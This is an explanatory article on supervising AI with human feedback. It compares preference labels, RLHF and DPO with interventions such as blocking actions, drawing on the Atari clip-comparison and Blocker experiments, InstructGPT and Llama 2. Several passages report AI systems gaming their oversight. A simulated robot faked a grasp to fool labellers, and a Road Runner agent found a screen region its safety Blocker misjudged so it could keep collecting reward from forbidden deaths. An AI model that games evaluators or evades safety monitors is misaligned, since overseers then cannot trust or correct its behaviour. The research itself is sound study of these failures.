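# Preference labels and direct interventions as ways to supervise AI systems, and what training language models on human feedback shows

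## Two ways to correct a learning system: judging its outputs and stepping in

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine learning methods that train a system on people's reactions to its behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write down a formula for success. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but a polite email or a tidy kitchen has no such score, so a person has to provide the signal. That person can judge the system's output or step in and change it. Many researchers regard judging as cheaper and say that it scales better, meaning that the human effort it needs stays manageable as systems and their tasks grow. As evidence, they usually cite the chat assistants that companies have trained on such judgements, especially ChatGPT.

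Suppose a language model drafts two versions of an email declining a meeting, one curt and one friendly, and the user picks the friendly one. That choice is a preference label, a judgement that one output or stretch of behaviour is better than another, made without producing anything better. A developer learns from it which draft the user preferred, but not why, or what would have been better than both. If the model offers only the curt draft, the user might instead edit it by striking out the opening line, adding an apology and proposing another date before sending it. The edit gives the developer the exact text of an acceptable email, but the user has to know what to write and take the trouble to write it.

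People use both kinds of feedback to change the system's policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action or its next words. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a policy as the function an agent uses to make decisions. This description covers machines as different as a language model, whose policy gives a probability for every possible next word, and a robot, whose policy gives one for every possible arm movement.

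Editing an output is one kind of intervention, which is a human act that changes what the system does or delivers. With a machine that moves, a supervisor can instead block an action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) have a person watch each action that a program proposes and replace any dangerous one with a safe one before it is carried out. The supervisor can also take over, controlling the machine for a while and then handing control back, as a driver does who grabs the wheel from an autopilot. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a developer can compare an edited output with the system's original, but after a takeover only the human's version exists, so the developer can only estimate what the robot would have done next.

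A demonstration is a complete example of the task that a person produces without reference to what the system did. It is not an intervention, because it changes nothing the system did. For example, a contractor might write an example answer to a question without seeing what the language model would have answered. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, group demonstrations with corrections as "instructive" feedback, because both convey what to do, and contrast them with "evaluative" feedback such as preferences (though one formalism they cite treats all of these as choices from a set of options). They also note that preferences and corrections concern behaviour the person has observed, while a demonstration concerns behaviour the person had to imagine.

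The difference also affects what a system can learn. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, uses the example of rally driving. An expert who demonstrates clean laps rarely shows how to get out of a skid. A car that imitates those laps will make small errors that accumulate until it reaches places where it has no example to follow. An expert who takes over during a skid shows the car how to recover. This distinction matters when reading the evidence, because much of the published case for preference labels compares them with demonstrations, not interventions.

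### How a preference label becomes a training signal

A network cannot train on a click. It needs a number for how wrong it currently is. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It assumes that each draft has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring draft A to draft B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

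$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two drafts have equal rewards, the chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. The chance of preferring the draft with the higher reward is 73% when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. Adding ten points to every draft's reward leaves these chances the same, because only the difference between rewards matters. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. They applied the formula to short video clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards of all the moments in a clip. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when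 one clip is obviously better.

The formula turns rewards into choice probabilities, but a developer starts with the choices and has to infer the rewards. The developer therefore trains a reward model, a network that scores any output, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each labelled pair, the penalty is $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ marks the preferred output and $l$ the rejected one. If the reward model scores the preferred, friendly email one point above the curt one, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the friendly email one point below, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the reward model for a language model often starts as a copy of that language model, with one added layer that outputs a single number.

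Once the reward model fits the labels, it scores outputs in the person's place. The policy writes new emails, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, makes high-scoring emails more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers subtract from each score a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, which is the model before this stage. A constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model has learned from outputs roughly like the reference policy's, so without the penalty the policy could drift to outputs where the scores are unreliable. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring reply every time.

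Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. They start from a known result: for any reward, the policy that best balances reward against drift has an exact formula,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the reply, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, and $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, because the sum behind it runs over every possible reply. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where only the gap between two rewards counts. Both replies answer the same request, so both carry the same $Z(x)$ term, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy and its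 reference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the labelled pairs. This is the direct preference loss, and the method built on it is known as DPO. Training on it raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The reward of a reply is now just a measure of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference policy did.

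At the start of training the two policies are identical, both logarithms are zero, and each pair has a weight of one half in the update. The weight falls to 0.27 for a pair that the policy ranks correctly by a gap of 1 and rises to 0.73 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap, so training concentrates on the policy's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. In their tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the direct loss did at least as well as RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives simpler implementation and more stable training as the method's main attractions.

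### Three uses of an intervention

The obvious way to use an intervention is to train the policy to imitate it. The developer treats the human's action as correct for that situation and raises the policy's probability of taking it, so the next refusal is more likely to include an apology and a new date.

How well this works depends on the quality of the corrections. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of corrections from eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. Measured against a strong policy that the researchers had trained separately, people's corrective actions were worse than both the policy's own actions and the actions in people's full demonstrations. This was partly because the person and the robot were pursuing different solutions, with one grasping an object from the left and the other from the right. The researchers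 therefore treat corrections mainly as hints about what to try. Their method adds a reward bonus for corrected moves, and the bonus has less influence as people intervene less.

A developer can also penalise the action that the human rejected. This requires only knowing that somebody stepped in, not having a good correction from them. Saunders and colleagues penalise the program for the action it proposed, even though that action never took place. When a human takes over the controls, it is harder to tell which actions were bad, because people react late. Spencer and colleagues deal with this by dividing each drive into stretches. They treat the early stretch, when the expert left the car alone, as good enough, and the last stretch before the takeover as bad. The first moments of the expert's driving may also count as bad, while the car is still in trouble. They also use everything the expert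 did at the wheel as an example to imitate.

On this reading, even inaction is feedback, and *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) builds its method on the same idea. This assumes that the supervisor steps in at the right moments. *Q-OIL* suggests that people respond more to a robot's lack of progress over some period than to any single bad action, which makes it harder to attribute the fault to one moment. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same division into good and bad stretches for a driving function but rejects the training methods that go with it, on the grounds that they perform well only when an expert intervenes consistently.

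When a user edits an email, the developer has both versions and can raise the probability of the new text while lowering that of the old. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the edit then works as a preference label, provided the user actually prefers the new version.

An intervention can also simply prevent harm, even if the policy learns nothing from it and tries the same action again. Saunders and colleagues separate merely poor actions, which a learner may take, from catastrophic ones, which the overseer finds unacceptable even on the first day of training. A car that is learning to drive may go slowly, for example, but it may not hit a pedestrian. A system that learns by trial and error avoids an action only after it has tried that action or a similar one, so a penalty cannot prevent the first accident. A preference label cannot prevent harm either if the behaviour being judged has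 already affected the world, though the delay hardly matters for an email that is still a draft. An emergency stop is purely preventive. It suggests no alternative and happens rarely, and Kaufmann and colleagues class it as supplementary feedback, which provides too little information to train a reward model by itself.

### The argument for preference labels

The argument that judging outputs is the form of supervision that scales rests on five premises. Four already appear in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who wanted to make human feedback practical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

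1. Judging is easier than doing. People can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot without being able to steer its joints through one. Zhang and colleagues compare the person who gives feedback to a sports coach, whose comments help athletes far more skilled than the coach, and they add that such guidance may take a learner further than a demonstration alone would. For text, Rafailov and colleagues say that relative judgements are "often easier to collect than expert demonstrations". The comparison is with demonstrations once more. A user who changes one wrong date in an email does not write it from scratch either.

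2. A judgement takes less time. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed 3 to 5 seconds for an average comparison of two clips, each of them a second or two long, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Text is slower going, because the labeller has to read the request and both replies first. Kaufmann and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to show more than two replies at once, so that a single reading of the context serves several comparisons. They also name the price of speed: each label conveys little. A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit of information, however long the drafts are.

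3. Someone else can give the judgement, and give it later. The developer stores the outputs, a labeller works through them the next day, and training goes on in the meantime. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it key to practicality that the system does not wait for the human and that the human need not be present all the time. Blocking allows no such delay. The overseer in the scheme of Saunders and colleagues has to watch constantly, and the environment has to run slowly enough for a person to react. A takeover makes similar demands. An edit is less strict, since a draft can wait, but the person best placed to fix it is usually the one who needed the email.

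4. A reward model spreads each label over many outputs. Once trained, it can score any number of outputs that nobody has looked at, and the policy learns from all of them. Christiano and colleagues could in this way train their systems while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions with the environment. The premise belongs to RLHF proper. In its basic form the direct preference loss gives up this step, because it trains only on the pairs that people have labelled.

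5. Deployed language models show that it works. Rafailov and colleagues, writing in 2023, called RLHF, together with its variant in which a model produces the labels, the most successful class of methods for preference learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest systems. Pairwise comparisons have become so common, Metz and colleagues observe, that people often use "RLHF" as though the last two letters stood for human preferences. Unlike the other premises, this one appeals to a track record. It favours preference labels over interventions only if developers also gave interventions a fair trial, and only if the labels did the work, and not the demonstrations on which developers usually train a language model first.

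## Two Atari experiments of 2017: comparing clips and blocking actions

In the summer of 2017, two groups of researchers published experiments on human feedback using Atari games, which are console games from the late 1970s and 1980s such as Pong and Space Invaders. Machine learning researchers like these games because they have built-in scores and a program can play them from the screen images alone, much faster than a person could. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of play, and concluded that human feedback had come to require little enough human time to be practical for the most advanced learning systems of the day. Saunders and colleagues had a person block dangerous moves, and concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments. Both experiments took roughly four to five hours of human time per game, so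 the labour people put in cannot explain why the first group's conclusion favoured preference labels while the second group's counted against interventions.

### Teaching a game from pairs of clips

Christiano and colleagues hid the score. They covered it with a black patch in all seven of their games, and they withheld the signals that normally tell a learning program that it has lost a life. The program could learn the aim of the game only from people's choices. Training ran as a loop of three processes, all working at the same time:

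1. The policy plays the game, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips out of the recorded play, each 25 timesteps (1.7 seconds) long, and sends them to a contractor. The contractor picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
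3. The reward model trains on the 3,000 most recent comparisons, and its updated predictions go back to the first process.

The contractors needed little expertise. They first played the game for five minutes, because a clip of under two seconds makes no sense to somebody who has never seen the game. They then followed a short instruction to choose the clip in which better things happen and to ignore how the player had got into its situation.

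Two details of the loop affect how much human labeling it needs. The reward model consisted of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions differed most, so that people would judge more informative pairs, though in some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. The contractors also gave fewer labels as training went on. They compared 500 pairs from a policy that was still acting at random, and after that the planned rate fell to half its initial value by 5 million frames and to a tenth by 45 million. The policy needs a usable reward model from the start, but the reward model also needs new labels when the policy reaches situations that nobody has judged yet.

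To measure how much hiding the score had reduced performance, the researchers trained the same algorithm on the real score. They also replaced the contractors with a program that always chose the higher-scoring clip, which gave them "synthetic" labels without human error. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

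The Atari games were harder, and the results varied a good deal. In Pong and in BeamRider, a shooting game, training on 3,300 synthetic labels matched training on the real score or came close. In Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels came close more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched the real score, although play improved substantially. The contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game. Their labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect labelling errors, disagreements between contractors labelling the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels in a few stretches of play. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips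 of that game are confusing. The results with human labels come from one run per game, while the other conditions had three.

Enduro, a car race, is the exception, because the policy trained on the contractors' choices beat the one trained on the real score. A program that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it can learn very little from the score. The contractors tended to favour any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking, even though the score did not reward partial progress.

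The researchers also used labels to teach behaviour for which no score existed. With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that its staff spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same backflip and got a less elegant result. With about 1,300 comparisons, the researchers trained a car in Enduro to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them.

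### How much human effort the clips saved

The paper claims that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and that a separate reward model reduces the "interaction complexity" by a factor of roughly a thousand.

The figure of 1% is consistent with the Atari numbers. A run lasted 50 million timesteps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the play. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the same work, puts the share at around 0.1%, as does Christiano and colleagues' abstract on the conference website. The Atari numbers do not support that lower figure.

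The factor of a thousand depends on what one counts. The saving is about 180-fold in footage and about 9,000-fold in judgements, since people gave one label for every 9,000 timesteps. Hours are the fairest measure of human labour. At 15 timesteps a second, 50 million timesteps amount to about 926 hours of play, and the labelling took about 5 hours, roughly a two-hundredth of the time needed to watch everything. That is still a large saving, but the alternative is hypothetical, since nobody would try to train an Atari player by scoring all 926 hours.

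Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost at $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for the day of computing that a run needed. They argued that cutting the number of labels further would therefore bring diminishing returns. But Leike and two co-authors, who had all worked on the paper, wrote in their announcement that the number of pairs, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems.

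The saving also depends on collecting labels throughout training. When the researchers collected all of the (synthetic) labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what was missing. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. A developer therefore cannot collect one batch of labels and train on it indefinitely, at least not with a policy that changes as much as these did. Even a steady supply of labels does not help if the labellers cannot see what the system is doing. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

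### Blocking catastrophes in Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner

Saunders and colleagues let their program learn each game from its score in the usual way, and the person only prohibited certain actions. Deaths in an Atari game do no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, an arbitrary rule that served as a toy example. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird runs from a coyote, it was losing a life on the first level.

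They chose these events because a person can prevent all of them at the last moment, for instance by moving the paddle up. The overseer therefore had to see the catastrophe coming but needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often happens hundreds of frames earlier.

For roughly the first four and a half hours, the researchers slowed the game down and one of them watched every frame, blocking and penalising catastrophic actions. The software stored every situation and proposed action, along with whether the human had blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and used this record to train the Blocker, a network that classifies actions as catastrophic or safe. The Blocker scores how likely an action is to be catastrophic, and the researchers set the threshold for blocking low, so that it would miss fewer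 dangerous actions even if it stopped some harmless ones. The Blocker then took over from the human permanently, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, blocking prevented every catastrophe, and the programs still learned to play well. Programs without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on programs it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, which it stopped every time.

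The researchers also tested whether the program could learn from the penalties and no longer need a Blocker. They removed the Blocker after the human phase and kept only the penalty, which in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything the program could gain by misbehaving. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped. The cause in Pong was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. Once the program avoided the forbidden zone, it saw no more examples of the penalty, and later training gradually overwrote what it had learned. Even after the program had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action at a dangerous moment kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers switched learning off, attempts at catastrophe fell from about 12 to 3 per thousand games, and to zero when the program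 also always took its most probable action.

The results in Road Runner were worse. Programs that learn this game tend to find that dying at a particular moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The score therefore rewards deaths that the Blocker is meant to prevent. With the first version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the program began to run along the top of the screen into the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, and deaths rose almost to the level without any oversight. The Blocker's training data presumably had no examples of a bird in that part of the screen. In effect, the program searched at random until it found a situation that the Blocker misjudged, and the extra points then reinforced the behavior.

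To repair the Blocker, the researchers went back through the 20,000 frames on which they had trained it, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, one fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight. The aim had been zero deaths, however, and at this rate ten million frames still bring about a thousand. The person correcting the labels was judging recorded behaviour at his own pace, as the contractors did with their clips, rather than intervening during play.

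### The human time-cost formula

Saunders and colleagues estimated what their scheme would cost elsewhere. The human has to stay until the Blocker has enough training data, so the time cost $C$ is the average time $t$ that the person needs per observation, multiplied by the number of observations:

$$C = t \times N_{\mathrm{all}}$$

The Blocker needs examples of both kinds, and safe ones are plentiful. The scarce ingredient is catastrophes. Let $N$ be the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and let $\rho$ be the number of observations that go by for each catastrophic one. Then $N_{\mathrm{all}} = \rho \times N$, and

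$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

In Pong, the Blocker had to learn one rule about the bottom of the screen. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophes were enough to train the Blocker, so the labeling took 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. But the program was untrained at first and often entered the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$, the number of observations per catastrophe, rose to about 100,000. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours each.

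The table varies one factor at a time. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Case in Pong | $t$ | $\rho$ | $N$ | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh program, as in the experiment | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Program that already avoids the zone | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
| The same, with the fastest possible overseer | 0.1 s | 100,000 | 120 | 14 days |
| The same, with a Blocker that needs half the examples | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 60 | 56 days |

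Human reaction time keeps $t$ above about 0.1 seconds, so faster responses can reduce the overseer's total time by a factor of eight at most. $N$ cannot shrink very far either if the Blocker is to be almost perfectly reliable. Only $\rho$ changes by orders of magnitude, and it changes in the wrong direction. As the policy improves, it makes fewer of the mistakes that the Blocker has to learn from, so the overseer spends more time watching between mistakes. A program that learns faster can even increase the human time needed, because its mistakes become rare sooner.

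Danger far from the starting point has the same effect. In Space Invaders the player starts on the left, and after a few blocked shots at the left barrier the program stayed in the corner, where it could not hit anything forbidden. It rarely went near the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that the human would have needed 70 hours to see enough shots at them. They avoided this by starting some games in the middle or on the right. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with ledges to fall from, the learning programs of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the relevant rooms. Saunders and colleagues say that overseeing this would take at least a year. At the Pong overseer's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years. In the conference version of the paper, they call keeping a human constantly ready "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms".

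### Teaching a goal and preventing harm

The contractors spent about five hours on 5,500 comparisons, and the Pong overseer spent a little over four hours on about 20,000 observations. Blocking was therefore quicker per judgement, at 0.8 seconds against more than 3. These working times do not suggest that preference labels scale while interventions do not. The pessimistic figures come from extrapolating to harder cases under a requirement that Christiano and colleagues never had to meet.

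The contractors who compared clips were teaching a goal. A reward model can be wrong about many clips and still teach a goal, as long as it pushes the policy in roughly the right direction. The contractors made mistakes and contradicted each other, and most of the policies improved anyway. The Blocker has to be right every time, because Saunders and colleagues count a single catastrophe as a failure. The death rate they reached in Road Runner therefore counted as a partial success, though it would be an excellent result for a method that teaches a goal.

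Labels given after the fact cannot meet this requirement. The instructions to the contractors in the clip experiment say that a clip in which the player dies is "definitely bad", but a contractor can only give that label once the player has died. A death in Atari does no harm, so the contractors could also work to a loose timetable, with half an hour's leeway at the start of a shift. The test with penalties alone suggests that accidents continue after the first one, since the program in Pong kept forgetting what it had learned from the penalties and relearned it only by causing more catastrophes.

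In the slides *Safe RL + Human Intervention*, Evans, one of the researchers behind the blocking experiment, considers two other ways to avoid the first accident. A developer could train the program in a simulator, but people are hard to simulate, and accidents that involve people matter most. Or the program could begin by imitating safe human play, but this is safe only if the imitation is perfect.

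A fairer comparison would give both methods the same task. Suppose a developer can tolerate some accidents and wants to teach a policy to avoid a rare kind. A reward model also needs examples of the rare event, so $\rho$ still matters. But software can search the recordings for the clips on which the reward model is least certain, so the labeller can skip the rest, whereas an overseer who has to prevent every accident must watch everything. Labelling would probably take less human time here, but the saving depends on how well the software finds the right clips, and neither paper reports a measurement of it.

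The formula's estimate of 110 days applies only when a person must guarantee that every mistake is caught. If interventions are used only to teach the system, the person can step in when it is convenient and ignore the other mistakes, as people do in the later takeover methods for robots. Developers who apply RLHF to language models, like Christiano and colleagues, don't need the guarantee, because they train on drafts that nobody has sent.

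### Bringing the hours down

Saunders and colleagues ended their paper with a list of remedies, most of which target one factor in their formula. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples lowers $N$, and the overseer might help by explaining exactly what made an action catastrophic, although explaining also takes time. Researchers can lower $\rho$ by making the program seek out dangerous situations early, while the human is still there to stop it, or by training it in a simulation to seek out catastrophes.

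Another remedy is to let the overseer rest whenever the program is far from danger or in familiar territory. Software would then have to call the human back when needed, without missing a single new kind of catastrophe. That requires the same near-perfect reliability that the Blocker failed to reach in Road Runner, so the main difficulty remains. A more practical variant, for systems that can wait, is for the software to hold back any action that seems to lead somewhere new until a person decides whether it is safe. The human then no longer needs quick reactions, and blocking becomes almost as flexible as labelling.

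In an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that ideally no human would have to watch and be ready to step in. He would prefer a Blocker trained in advance, or a system that notices when a situation is new and asks for feedback only then. He also took from the experiment that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than saying which action would be best, a lesson he thought might apply to other techniques. This is close to the usual argument for preference labels, that judging is easier than doing, though it comes from a study of interventions.

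Later researchers did reduce the human time needed, though only for simple hazards. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the same formula for a Blocker that looks several steps ahead in a learned model of the environment, so it can also prevent accidents that need early action, such as a collision by a sliding puck that cannot stop at once. Human oversight took about three hours for the puck and a simulated arm, and about five for a four-legged robot. The researchers kept $\rho$ low by sometimes starting the robot next to the obstacle, which works only if somebody already knows where the obstacle is. They also withheld the penalty for collisions so that the robot would not learn to stay away too soon. The overseer needed only about 0.1 seconds per label, because recognising a collision takes no thought. At that speed, three to five hours yield 108,000 to 180,000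 labels, at least five times as many as in Pong, so much of the reduction in human time came from faster labelling. Catastrophes fell almost to zero only in the puck tasks.

Another approach lets people judge behaviour before it happens. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a simulated arena where a program collects apples and must not fall off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each steering through the arena while keeping away from the edge. A network learned from their recordings to predict what the program would see after any sequence of moves, so it could generate videos of events that had never happened. Another contractor spent ten hours on these generated videos, drawing a curve under each clip to show how good or bad every moment was. A reward model learned from the curves, and the program then planned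 its moves using both networks.

In training, this produced 3 to 20 times fewer falls than conventional reinforcement learning, and all of them were mistakes by contractors during the exploration. The conventional program fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. It eventually played better, collecting all three apples per game, while the program trained with the other method averaged two. When the researchers replaced the curves with simple labels (good, unsafe or neutral), the program trained on them collected barely one apple.

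Judgements normally come too late to prevent harm, but people can judge imagined behaviour in advance if somebody has built a good enough simulator. The method took 170 hours of human work, 160 of them spent steering rather than judging, compared with four or five hours in the Atari experiments. It also needs situations that look dangerous before they are. When a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, there is no such warning, because the cup can go from safe to broken almost instantly. Rahtz and colleagues add that they cannot tell how well their figures would carry over to a real task such as loading a dishwasher.

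## InstructGPT and Llama 2: comparisons against written demonstrations

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons to teach a program an Atari game. By 2023, Meta had collected more than 1.4 million to train one family of chat models, Llama 2. This growth is the main evidence that preference labels scale, and most of it comes from Llama 2 and OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Both companies also paid people to write demonstrations, so the two projects show how judging responses compares with writing them.

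### A trial run on Reddit summaries

OpenAI first tried the method at scale on a narrower task, summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with about 123,000 posts whose writers had included a short summary. They trained several models to imitate these summaries, which served as free demonstrations. They then hired labellers to choose the better of two summaries of the same post, collected about 65,000 choices, and trained some of the models further with RLHF.

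People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preference labels to the Reddit authors' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only imitated the authors was preferred 43% of the time. Part of this gain came from length, since the models trained on labels learned to write longer summaries. Length explains about a third of the gap in the comparison between two 6.7-billion-parameter models. The demonstrations were also a weak baseline, since labellers gave full marks to only 23% of the Reddit authors' summaries, compared with 45% of those from the larger model trained on preference labels.

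### The three stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. They started with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had selected with a screening test, supplied the human feedback. The training had three stages:

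1. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 requests, most of which they had also written themselves. GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations.
2. For about 33,000 requests, the models produced between four and nine replies each, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from the first stage answered about 31,000 customer requests and learned from the reward model's scores. This stage used no new human labels.

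Each of the $K$ replies in a ranking can be paired with $K-1$ others, and every pair counts once, so a ranking contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. Four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,000 requests therefore produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped.

These pairs contain less information than the same number of separate choices. If a contractor ranks reply A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds no new information. A strict ranking of nine replies carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one training dataset, the same reply appeared in up to eight pairs and the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern. They solved this by processing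 all pairs from one request together.

For many requests, judging the replies may well also have taken longer than writing one. Before ranking the replies, a contractor scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts. By contrast, half of the demonstrations for contractor-written requests had 18 tokens or fewer, which is about fourteen words (a token is a word or part of a word).

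### The drift penalty in numbers

In the third stage, Ouyang and colleagues used the model trained on demonstrations, $\pi_{\mathrm{demo}}$, as the reference policy. With the drift penalty subtracted, a reply earned

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{demo}}(y\mid x)}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.02, so the penalty reaches one point when the logarithm reaches 50, for instance when each token in a 50-token reply has become 2.7 times more probable. A one-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference, so the policy can change a good deal before the penalty outweighs an improvement that labellers would notice.

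Despite the penalty, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation after reinforcement learning. Raising $\beta$ a hundredfold did not restore these abilities in the smallest model, and it lowered the reward. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third stage recovered most of the lost performance.

### What the rankings added

Labellers preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3. But these results combine the effects of the demonstrations and the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues isolated the effect of the rankings by comparing InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward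 difference of about one point. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

This is good evidence that rankings add something the demonstrations had not provided, but weaker evidence that they are a better use of money than more demonstrations. InstructGPT had learned from both kinds of data, while the model it was compared with had learned only from demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show what OpenAI would have achieved by spending the same money on more demonstrations. The extra training stage also used about twelve times as much computing as imitation did, 60 petaflop/s-days against 4.9 (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, sustained for a day). Together, the two stages still used less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that GPT-3 had required.

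### Llama 2 and the move to comparisons

In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues (2023) at Meta also began with demonstrations. They first tried millions of examples from public datasets, but got better results using only several thousand that annotators had written carefully. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. When they manually checked 180 examples, they were surprised to find that the model's replies were often as good as the ones people had written, so they decided to put more of the annotators' time into comparisons. They eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

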